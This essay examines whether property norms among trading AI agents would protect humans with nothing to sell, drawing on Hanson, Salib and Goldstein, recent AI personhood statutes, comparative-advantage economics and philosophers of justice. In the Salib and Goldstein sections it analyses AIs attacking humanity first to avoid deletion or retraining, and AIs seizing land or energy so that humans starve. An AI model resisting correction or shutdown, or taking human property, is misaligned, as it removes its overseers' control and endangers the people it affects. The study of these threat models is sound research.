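# Would property norms among trading AI agents protect humans who have nothing to offer?

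## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can search, write code, send messages, and place and pay for orders. Economists and AI researchers have asked for some years what would happen to people if such programs did nearly all the work. One answer is that people would live on income from their land, shares, patents and savings, even though nobody paid for human work any longer. On this view, the agents would respect people's property because a trading economy needs rules about who owns what.

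In the imagined world, machines do nearly every task better or more cheaply than a person can, so no employer has a reason to hire a person. There are also many AI agents, which buy from one another, run firms, and compete for energy and computing power. (If there were a single all-powerful AI, the question would not come up, because that AI would have nobody it needed to keep rules with.) A human in this world is a *pure owner*, someone who lives on income from property and sells no labour. A retired dentist living on her investments is already one. She still takes part in trade by spending money, but no business depends on her work.

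### The terms

A *norm* is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect the others to follow it and to respond when someone breaks it. For example, customers queue at a bakery even though no law requires it, and they tell off anyone who pushes in.

A *property right* is a claim, which other people recognise, to use a thing, keep others from using it and pass it on. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, lend it or sell it, and if a stranger takes it, the neighbours and the police side with her. Unlike a good lock, her right constrains only people who accept it.

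*Expropriation* means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment. A burglar does this, and so does a town council that takes part of a woman's garden for a road and pays her half of what the land is worth. If the council paid her the full value, it would be forcing her to sell, but not expropriating her.

A rule is *self-enforcing* when each party has reason to keep it as long as the others do, even without an outside enforcer. For example, where everyone else drives on the right, a driver has reason to do the same even without traffic police, because driving on the left would risk a crash. Property today depends heavily on courts and police staffed by humans. If AI agents held most of the power, those courts could no longer compel them, and human owners would have to rely on rules that the agents had their own reasons to keep.

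A *focal point* is an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Two friends who agreed to meet at a station but forgot to say where will probably both go to the big clock. Inherited law might be a focal point for AI agents because it already exists, all of them would know it, and any rival scheme would first require them to negotiate who gets what.

### Hanson's retirement argument

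Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the argument in 2009. He had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill, and lower in status than themselves. About two dozen experts at a workshop would accept robots of vast ability as long as the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what mattered most.

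Hanson compares choosing robots to choosing a country to emigrate to. Besides company she knew and liked, a person who had to leave her country would want a place where her skills were well paid, goods were cheap, and her life and belongings were safe. She would hardly look for a country whose inhabitants were dim and sickly, or choose one by their answers to a survey about values. By the same tests, Hanson argues, while robots are not yet far ahead of people, people should want them to be capable, peaceful partners in production, under a law that both sides accept as a way of settling disputes. If robots get what they want mainly by offering something in exchange, what they want does not matter much to their trading partners.

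Hanson compared the later period, when machines are far more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has little skill to sell, so she no longer cares whether the locals value her skills and mainly cares whether they leave her property alone. He concluded that if robots keep the peace among themselves by the same law they use with humans, humans could have a long and prosperous future, with enough income for a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world. He inferred that people should work hardest at creating and preserving good law, and worry less about whether robots share their values.

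The retiree abroad is protected because the locals own houses and bank accounts under the same laws as she does, and they need those laws for themselves. There is a separate literature on whether AIs would likewise fear for their own holdings if they seized human ones.

Hanson (2016) argued in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that once robots do nearly all jobs, human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate. He guessed that the economy might then double roughly every month, compared with every fifteen years when he wrote, and that asset values would double about as fast. At one doubling a month, $10,000 in a fund that kept pace would grow to about $41 million in a year. Someone who started with nothing would still have nothing, and Hanson warned that humans without sufficient assets, insurance or charity could starve.

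In a variant in the same essay, the machines are brain emulations, which are software copies of particular scanned human brains. Emulations would crowd into a few dense, hot cities. Humans would control most of the rest of the Earth and live on their investments in the emulations' economy. The emulations could easily buy the remaining land, but Hanson expected that they would not care enough to. He observed that people today rarely kill retirees and take their belongings, and he called it a reasonable hope that emulations would leave retired humanity in peace. He thought the main danger was wars or revolutions among the machines, which, running at a thousand times human speed, might go through a few millennia of history in a few calendar years.

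### Five premises

Hanson's conclusion follows fairly easily if we grant its condition. Most of the disagreement is about what must be true for that condition to hold and for the question to matter.

1. Humans own something when their work loses its value.
2. There are several AIs, and none of them dominates the rest.
3. The AIs could take human property.
4. One body of law covers both groups, so that the rules protecting AI property protect human property too.
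5. That law continues through the transition to a world in which AIs do nearly everything.

The claim assumes that AIs could take human property, because the question matters only if they could. If humans could still stop a seizure, they would not depend on anyone's norms to protect them.

The claim assumes that humans own property, and this has to be true of each person it is meant to protect. High average wealth wouldn't help a tenant with debts and no savings. Unlike Hanson's retiree, who needs only to be left alone, she needs someone to keep paying her. She would depend on a state pension or welfare, and so on a government that could still tax the new economy and chose to spend the proceeds on her.

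AIs are not separate individuals in the way people are, because they can make exact copies of themselves, share what they have learned, and perhaps merge. Some critics therefore expect a population of AIs to fuse into something close to one agent, in which case the trading economy and its norms would disappear.

The argument depends most on the premise that the same law covers AIs and humans. Hanson assumed this without arguing for it. Opponents can accept everything else he wrote and reply that AIs might respect one another's property while denying humans any.

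Hanson's own 2016 essay gives some reason to doubt that existing institutions would continue. He allowed that robots might gradually take over people's roles while cities, industries and firms changed little. But he wrote that much of the existing order could carry over if brain emulations came first, because they would fit human institutions. If ordinary robots replaced humans directly, the change would be more jarring and more likely to sweep existing arrangements away. AI has so far followed this second route, since nobody has emulated a human brain. Language models may fit human institutions better than the software Hanson had in mind, because developers train them on human writing, but this is a conjecture, since they do not yet run an economy.

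### The camps

Hanson's critics usually group him with Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason University, and Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of advanced AI. According to one critic, the group believes that AI will resemble earlier technologies, such as new means of communication, that humans will remain dominant, and that AIs will respect the existing legal system because they gain from trading with people.

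Barnett answered that this described his view poorly. He expects AI to raise the rate of economic growth, which he thinks recent technologies did not do. He thinks biological humans are very unlikely to stay dominant by almost any measure, and expects artificial minds and humans who upgrade their cognition to take most of the wealth and power. He also expects fundamental legal reforms. He expects humans to become economically obsolete, but peacefully, with time to arrange a comfortable retirement or to join the AIs by uploading their minds. When the critic asked what trade could mean for people with nothing to sell, Barnett replied that retired people also trade, exchanging their property and welfare payments for goods and services.

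Given this correction, a critic cannot refute Barnett by proving that AIs will not need human workers, because he says so himself. His argument requires only that reforms carry old property titles over into the new system, not that present law survive intact. He also concedes that he does not expect most AIs to be as separate from each other as humans are, and he likened counting them to counting ants, where one may count insects or colonies.

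Some opponents expect AIs to shut humans out of a property system that works well for its members, while others doubt that there would be many independent AIs.

Whether AIs should be able to own things at all is a separate debate, mostly among lawyers and philosophers. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and enter contracts, so that the legal system can hold them accountable. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that an agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so a court can influence its behavior by threatening to take these away. The article also concedes that a capable AI might use such rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), by contrast, argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be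 unjustified and disastrous.

This disagreement matters to the retirement argument because Hanson's robots own property themselves. An AI that owns nothing has no possessions that a general respect for property would protect.

### Who can own what in late 2026

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Only legal persons, meaning entities that can have rights and duties, can own property. Humans and companies are both legal persons, so an entity doesn't have to be conscious to be one. AI Frontiers notes that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, and four states have passed statutes to keep it that way.

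Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood, in a short 2022 law that also covered environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. The law's supporters were worried mainly about rights for nature. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant legal personhood to AI or to recognise it, and applies the same bar to weather, plants and astronomical objects. Its definition covers the rights and obligations of an individual or any other person, so it also rules out company-style status. Tennessee followed on 28 April 2026. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine.

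Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, by AI Frontiers' count, and recent versions in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AIs from owning property. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). But Ohio's AI bills, including one against AI marriage, were stuck in committee in November, and the committee's chair told News 5 Cleveland that none was ready for a vote (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*). The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in mid-2026.

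The Regulatory Review objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or separates present systems from later ones. This is awkward for Hanson's argument, because he wanted humans and robots to live under a law acceptable to both, and these states have classified robots as things with no date for review.

But the statutes do not settle whether a company, which is a legal person, may have only AI agents in charge. Argentina has come closest to deliberately allowing this. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Javier Milei proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and operate, with human shareholders allowed but not required. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be accountable for its conduct, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that personhood would bring such entities under the law,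 so the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

Strictly, the bill would not make an AI an owner. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out that the company would hold the rights, obligations and assets. But the original text permitted a company with no human shareholder and a board of AI agents, which would come very close to AI ownership in practice. In August Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the ruling bloc in the Senate, announced that the bloc would seek to require responsible humans. The bill was still in committee in late September, when Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, collected objections from lawyers and technologists who think it would be hard to hold any person responsible, even when one is on the register.

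AI agents already trade on other people's accounts. Programs have bought and sold shares for banks and funds for decades, and newer agents can compare prices, fill a basket and pay with their user's money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human has looked at the terms. The parties to that contract are the people or firms for whom the programs act. The user owns the goods and owes the money, and an agent that is switched off leaves no property behind. Present markets can therefore show how agents bargain, but they show little about how an agent would treat other people's property if it had some of its own to lose.

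## Would humans really have nothing to trade, and what does the fate of horses show?

Hanson's retiree lives off her property because nobody will pay for her work. Some economists doubt that people would ever be in that position, citing *comparative advantage*, the principle that a party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain why countries trade. If it also holds between people and AIs, humans could keep earning wages, and AIs would have a reason to want them around.

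### Why the worse worker still gets hired

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate the principle with a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost billing, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. The $500 is Alice's opportunity cost, meaning what she gives up by using her time this way. If Alice's rate doubled, she would give up $1,000, and Betty could charge more.

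The economist Noah Smith has applied this reasoning to AI, and Salib and Goldstein follow him. They imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers and does every job better than a human, including looking after its own server racks. But it has a limited number of computer chips, and it can't use a chip to find primes while that chip is steering a maintenance robot. It might therefore trade with a person who tends the racks, perhaps offering the formula for a vaccine, which it could work out with little computation. The better the AI became at finding primes, the more primes it would give up by doing its own maintenance.

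So if Alice's time is worth enough elsewhere, she and Betty can both gain at some price. But Alice will never pay more than $500, however much Betty's rent and food cost, so comparative advantage doesn't guarantee Betty a wage she can live on.

### A wage that does not cover the rent

Suppose that machines can get 10 units of goods a year from a plot of land, say by covering it with solar panels. A person needs the food and space of one plot to live, and a year of her work is worth 2 units to any AI that hires her. If an AI pays her 1 unit for that work, both gain from the trade. But a landlord who can get 10 units from a machine tenant will not rent the plot to her for less. Even if she earned the full 2, she would be 8 units short of the rent.

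Textbook examples of comparative advantage usually leave out what it takes to keep workers alive. They assume two countries whose people would survive without trade, and show how to make the best use of those people. In the plot example, keeping the worker alive uses land worth 10 a year and yields work worth 2. An AI that cared only about output would hire her if somebody else fed her, but would not feed her just to get her work.

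Now suppose she owns a plot. She can live on it, or rent it out for 10 and rent another for 10, and either way she can spend her wage of 2 on other things. If better machines raise the yield to 40, the rent she would pay and the rent she would receive both rise to 40. A worker without land would then be 38 short instead of 8. Half a plot would not be enough even at the old yield, since 5 in rent and 2 in wages add up to 7, and a plot rents for 10.

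The result depends on land being scarce and on machines competing for it. If land were plentiful enough that a plot rented for 1, the same wage of 2 would support her comfortably. Economic models of full automation reach different conclusions about wages partly because they rest on different assumptions about what is scarce.

### What the models say about wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work. Suppose that software needs three units of computing power to do what a nurse does in an hour, and that each unit could earn $10 in other work. The nurse's wage then settles at $30 an hour, because above that price a hospital would use the software.

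Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands, but may leave some supplementary work to humans because computing power has more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that much of today's work "may never be automated". Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that his paper can be read as a formal version of the opportunity-cost argument.

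Workers' share of total income still goes to zero in this model. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power, and the economy also has 100 units of actual computing power, workers receive half of all income. If the economy has 9,900 units, they receive 1 percent, even if each of them earns as much as before. Workers can therefore earn a decent wage while their share vanishes, but a decent wage isn't guaranteed. If software improved at nursing faster than at other work, and soon needed only one unit to replace an hour of the nurse's work, her wage would drop from $30 to $10.

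In Restrepo's basic model, people and computing power are the only inputs, so people and machines don't compete for land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the model for defining advanced AI in economic terms, and describe its predictions as being about a world with abundant computing resources. The wage in the model may be respectable, but whether a person could live on it would depend on the price of food and housing, and so on what other resources people and machines were competing for.

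In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages would change as machines take over ever more complex tasks. Automation pushes wages down by leaving people fewer tasks, while investment in new capital pushes them up because people produce more with more equipment. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages may rise forever. If human tasks can only get so complex and machines reach that limit, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. A scarce input that nobody can produce more of, such as land, may make the decline worse.

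Good wages on the way to full automation would be weak evidence about wages afterwards. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of American national income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering that share further. That estimate applies to an economy that still needs people to work alongside machines. In Korinek and Suh's bounded case, wages could do well for years and then collapse once machines can do the remaining tasks.

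### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask whether AIs would leave humans alone in the first place. They consider AIs whose goals differ somewhat from those of the companies that own them, and which have some chance of winning a war with humanity but could not win one easily. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain such an AI whenever it likes, and the authorities would help if the AI resisted. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee the attack have a reason to attack sooner.

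Salib and Goldstein put invented numbers on the choice:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If the humans keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

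One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted while still letting their owners put them to work. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer from humans to AIs. The AIs have to end up with more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and the humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If the prize is 5,000, humans could hand over 1,500 and keep 3,500, which meets both conditions. But if the prize is 3,999, any transfer above 1,000 leaves humans with less than 3,000, so no version of the right works. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs humans money every time they keep it.

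Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A treaty against war would be worthless, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. A contract to swap computing time for a vaccine is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. In their model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than 5,000, the most it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then better for each side than war, provided that each expects the other to keep it. Mutual attack also remains stable, since a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help to signal peaceful intentions.

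In the total of 5,001, a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would in general just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, the sum approaches 5,000 but never exceeds it. That is a steep discount of about 20 percent a year if there is one deal a day, but only about 3 percent if there is one a week. The numbers are illustrative, and gains that grew over time would help the case for peace. Still, an impatient AI, or one that expected to be replaced soon, might prefer to attack.

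Salib and Goldstein write that their proposal would fail in the long run if nobody wanted human work. AIs might still buy land, machines or chips from people, but once people had sold these, human safety would depend on human labour remaining valuable. If both sides expected trade to end, conflict could start well before then, because each would want to attack first. When Filan pressed him on this in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib replied that it matters a lot that the end of comparative advantage not be obvious in advance, and that both sides need to believe the trade could go on indefinitely.

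The destruction caused by war would still give people some protection. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AIs were certain to win, they would expect 80 percent, and they would gain by fighting whenever humans held more than 20 percent. As the AIs' weapons became more precise, war would destroy less, and the share that humans could safely hold would shrink.

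The model also treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that copies of one system with identical goals may act as one decision-maker. But a game with only one AI player cannot show whether rules that many AIs keep among themselves would extend to people.

### Cheap copies

Betty has a job because Alice cannot do two jobs at once, but an AI can copy itself. If Alice could hire a perfect copy of herself for $2 an hour, her half-hour tax return would cost her $1, and Betty could charge no more than that. Critics of the comparative advantage argument therefore expect human wages to fall to the cost of running another copy.

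Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would probably not be short of time, but they argue that either chips or electricity would be scarce instead, because every copy needs both to run. If energy is scarce, they concede that an AI would have a strong incentive to take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark", because humans need energy to live and the AI would use less of it by doing the work itself. If chips are scarce, the outlook is better for humans, who don't need chips to live. An AI could trade them food and power, which it would have in plenty, for their labor, and save its chips for work it valued more.

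The reply works as long as chips stay scarce and the things people need stay cheap. That could be a long time, but people can manufacture chips, and AIs that valued them would have good reason to build more chip factories and power plants. Those take land, energy and materials that people also need. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI short of energy might develop fusion reactors, which would make chips the bottleneck again. That may be right, but an AI that could build fusion reactors could presumably build chip factories too.

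Dealing with humans might also take too much time to be worthwhile. Filan imagined server racks so finely tuned that explaining to a human cleaner which parts she could touch, and with which broom, would take longer than doing the job. Salib agreed that the effort of arranging a trade can prevent it even when the trade itself would benefit both sides. He also agreed that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on, and said that a huge oversupply of workers could push wages down to almost nothing.

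People might keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them, as many do with nurses, priests and live musicians. Salib and Goldstein expect people to go on hiring one another even without that preference, because hiring AIs away from more valuable work would be expensive. But customers would need money to pay these workers, and if AIs did not pay for human work, that money would have to come from people who owned something.

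### The horses

The 1920 Census of Agriculture counted about 25 million horses and mules on American farms, close to the highest number ever. Farms then had about a quarter of a million tractors. By 1960 they had more than four and a half million tractors and about three million horses and mules. Farmers bred fewer animals and sold many of the old ones for slaughter.

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased demand for horses. Railways carried more goods than canals and wagons had, and horses hauled those goods to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from a century of evidence that machines and horses went well together. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief said he expected the role of humans as the most important factor of production to diminish, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

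The comparison holds for wages. Horses could still pull a plough, and a farmer with a tractor could still have found odd jobs for one. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which Britain's working horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Around the time of the First World War, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers who switched to tractors could grow something else on it. In the terms of the plot example, the horse's work was worth 2 and the field that fed it was worth 10.

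Unlike horses, people can own property. No horse owned the field it grazed on, so when the field became worth more for other purposes, the farmer collected the gain. A horse also could not refuse to be sold or take anyone to court. A person can own land, shares or a patent, and when machines make these more valuable, her income rises even as her wage disappears. People can also vote for taxes and pensions. Horse numbers in the United States recovered somewhat after 1960, mainly because people liked riding them, but those horses still depended on owners willing to pay for them.

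Leontief's comparison is therefore a fair warning to someone who has only her work to sell. In the plot example, she would need at least 8 units a year from someone else. The woman who owns a plot needs no such help because her AI tenant pays her 10 units a year in rent, but the tenant may be strong enough to take the land. If it did and she died, it would save the rent and lose only her work, which is worth at most 2 units a year. The gains from trading with her are too small to protect her, so she is safe only if the AIs have another reason to respect her title.

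## Can rules based on mutual benefit cover those who bring no benefit?

The woman who rents her plot to an AI needs the AI to have some reason, apart from the value of her work, to respect her title. AIs would presumably want property rules for their own dealings, as people do, and those rules might cover her too. On the view philosophers call *justice as mutual advantage*, just rules are the ones self-interested people keep because each of them gains when all of them do. If everyone in a village steals chickens, for example, nobody raises any, so even the thieves would do better under a rule against stealing. The villagers would have a reason to extend the rule to a newcomer who could raise or steal chickens. It is less clear what they would owe a newcomer who could do neither.

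Philosophers who discuss this problem usually have in mind infants, animals or people with severe disabilities. A human among far stronger AIs would be in a similar position.

### Hume's weak creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its best-known form in 1751, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argues that people have rules of property only because the rules are useful, and he supports this by imagining situations in which they would be useless. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother to own things, just as nobody owns the air. After a shipwreck, survivors grab whatever keeps them afloat without asking whose it is. Property rules are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but people can produce more by working.

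Hume then imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us regret treating it badly. He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we had to respect. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he writes. A family dog has a basket in much this sense. The family is happy to let the dog keep it, but they would break no rule by taking it for laundry.

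Hume's test is whether the creatures can resist, not whether they can do useful work. Humans who couldn't find a job but could still wreck a power grid would pass it, at least to some extent. The humans in the retirement argument are in a weaker position, since the argument assumes that AIs could take their property.

Hume says that people plainly stand in this relation to animals, and that the great superiority of Europeans over the Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken, since the Indians were weaker but could resist. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) points out that Hume does not discuss the case further, so it is hard to know how he would have defended calling the Europeans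 unjust as well as inhumane. The remark is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to live under the protection of a stronger group, because the Europeans dropped the rules when they imagined they were strong enough, and did not then treat the Indians with the gentleness that Hume thought humanity required.

Hume also mentions that men in many nations had barred women from owning property. He thought men were strong enough to keep this up if they stuck together, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and win a share in the rights of society. Shutting out a group takes cooperation, and some of those cooperating may have ties to the people they shut out.

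### Would kindness be enough?

Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, thinks critics make Hume sound harsher than he was. In Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, a father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay, and a rich man has a moral obligation to share with people in need. Sugden suggests that Hume may have had in mind the law of his day, which required every parish in Britain to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. On this reading, duties of humanity and duties of justice can be equally binding, and differ only in how people come to feel them. A person feels sympathy for a hungry child directly, but respects a rich man's right to his third house only because she sees the value of a general rule about houses.

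This helps the weak if the strong feel sympathy. Hume was describing human psychology, though, and an AI might keep every rule that served its interests without feeling any. Parish relief also gave paupers only food and shelter, which is much less than ownership. If AIs took the woman's plot and gave her enough to live on, they might satisfy Hume's duty of humanity, but she would lose her income of 10 a year and depend on their continued kindness.

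### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a purely self-interested person has reason to accept moral constraints. The book starts from situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders post goods to each other on the same day, and either can cheat by sending an empty box. Using the payoffs from Salib and Goldstein's war game, in thousands, each trader gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0.

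Gauthier's solution is to ask which disposition, rather than which single act, benefits a person most. A *constrained maximizer* keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise looks after her own interests. A *straightforward maximizer* cheats whenever cheating benefits him. If traders can tell the two apart, few will be willing to send the cheat anything.

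Suppose the payoffs are the same, half the traders are constrained and half are cheats, and in 80 percent of meetings both sides see correctly what the other is. When two constrained traders recognise each other, both send their goods, and when they don't, neither does.

- A constrained trader gets 2.6 on average from her own kind. From cheats she gets 0.8, because she is sometimes fooled. Her overall average is 1.7.
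- A cheat gets 1.8 on average from constrained traders and 1 from other cheats, so his overall average is 1.4.

If the traders read each other correctly only 60 percent of the time, the constrained trader's average falls to 1.4 and the cheat's rises to 1.8. The two averages are equal at about 71 percent accuracy. So restraint benefits a trader when others can recognise it and respond with restraint.

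Suppose a strong trader can take 3 from a defenceless person without risk, and she has no goods to send him. If he leaves her alone, he gives up 3 and gets nothing in return. His trading partners don't need him to spare her either, because they only need to know that he keeps his agreements with them.

Gauthier accepted this result. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted by Sugden). He expected readers to find this offensive, and advised them to trust theory over intuition and to ask how much weight an intuition can have if morality is to be part of rational choice (quoted in Van Schoelandt 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*).

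Gauthier did give property some protection before bargaining began. His condition, taken from John Locke, is that people may not bring into the bargaining what they gained by making others worse off, unless they did so to avoid a loss of their own. If this bound everyone, the woman's plot would be safe. But Gauthier defended the condition as something rational people accept in order to cooperate on good terms, and an AI that didn't want her cooperation wouldn't have that reason.

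In *Strategic Justice* (2018), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf objects to the condition itself, arguing that property rights are part of what people gain by cooperating, so a theory of mutual advantage can't assume them beforehand. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, quotes this objection and uses it against Vanderschraaf's own theory. The objection also applies to the retirement argument. Someone who hopes that AIs will respect human titles because property rules are useful to AIs can't start by assuming those titles are settled.

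### Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, objected that justice matters most where power is very unequal, which is where Hume thought it did not apply. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) he proposed that rules are just if nobody who wants terms that others can also accept could reasonably reject them. A weak person's objection then counts as much as a strong person's. Barry thereby abandons the theory of mutual advantage, since people in his theory keep the rules because they want to justify themselves to others, even when breaking the rules would benefit them.

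Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, argued in 1990 that people have claims of justice because of what they are like, such as what they need, whether or not they are useful to others. This rejects the theory that justice rests on mutual advantage. But a defender of that theory could use another of his points, that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have organised the work. A man who cannot read may work well on a farm but not in an office, so a society that replaces its farms with offices makes him unable to contribute.

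If societies can make people unable to contribute, they can also make them able to, for example by installing ramps. But as Eriksson observes, self-interested people would redesign their workplaces only if the gains to them exceeded the costs. If a ramp costs $5,000 and the work of the man who needs it is worth $2,000 to the others, they won't build it. Self-interested AIs could likewise slow down their markets so that humans could take part, but they would do so only if they gained more from human participation than they lost by slowing down.

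Martha Nussbaum (2006), in *Frontiers of Justice*, argued that social contract theories confuse who writes the rules with whom the rules are for. People who cannot take part in a negotiation can still be among those whose interests the negotiators must protect. She held that dignity entitles each person to a minimum of certain capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and move about safely, and she extended a version of this to animals. In her theory, people cooperate partly out of concern for one another, so she too abandons mutual advantage as the basis for the rules.

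Nussbaum criticized, among others, the political philosopher John Rawls, who set aside severe and permanent disabilities while working out his principles. In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark (2009) discusses the tension between limiting justice to people of roughly equal ability and holding that people have claims because they are persons.

These replies may well be right about what the strong ought to do, in which case an AI that seized the woman's plot would be acting unjustly. But the retirement argument was attractive because it seemed to protect humans even from AIs that didn't care about justice. If AIs did care about human dignity, humans would be fairly safe whether or not the AIs needed property rules among themselves.

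### Finding something for the weak to contribute

Other philosophers have tried to keep the theory by showing that everyone contributes something, even if only by restraint. If two musicians live next door to each other and each needs quiet to practise, each contributes by staying silent while the other plays. Perhaps, then, everyone who refrains from theft and violence contributes to the general peace. But a person who could do little damage has little to offer by refraining. Vanderschraaf makes this point himself, and Eriksson agrees.

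Eriksson also considers the suggestion that people with severe disabilities contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. She replies that people without disabilities can trust too, and that the benefit may not cover the cost of support. Others have suggested that vulnerable people contribute love, or have standing because somebody loves them. Many parents would insist on protection for a disabled child, but they may die before the child does, and it seems wrong for anyone's survival to depend on being lovable.

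Sisson and DeNicolo proposed that people contribute simply by leaving others to pursue their own gains in peace. In return they may expect the same, but no share of anyone's resources. Eriksson thinks this helps very little, because a person who can't work may starve even if others leave them in peace. It would suit Hanson's retiree much better, because she already has property and only needs others to leave it alone. But respecting her property still costs the AI tenant 10 a year in rent, and her promise not to disturb the AIs is worth nothing to them if she couldn't disturb them anyway.

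### Vanderschraaf's game

Vanderschraaf (2011) argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that mutual-advantage theory does not need to limit benefits to contributors. He suggests that without this limit, people might even complain that the theory includes too many. The model in his later book explains how self-interested people could keep a rule that protects someone who gives them nothing. The basic idea is that contributors can punish one another for neglecting her.

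As Eriksson describes the game, players meet repeatedly in pairs, with no fixed last round. In each meeting, a provider has a good to divide with a recipient. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could keep everything without reprisal from her. Under Vanderschraaf's rule, a provider must offer half to any innocent person, active or not, and becomes guilty by offering less. Other providers then give the guilty player nothing when he is a recipient, and active recipients reject even his generous offers when he is a provider. A greedy provider therefore shares with the helpless so that he can keep dealing with everyone else.

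Players change roles at random and each is sometimes inactive, so they have a reason to prefer the sharing rule to one that ignores inactive people. Eriksson reports that a player would gain from the sharing rule even if every recipient she met as a provider were inactive, as long as she was inactive herself more than about 29 percent of the time.

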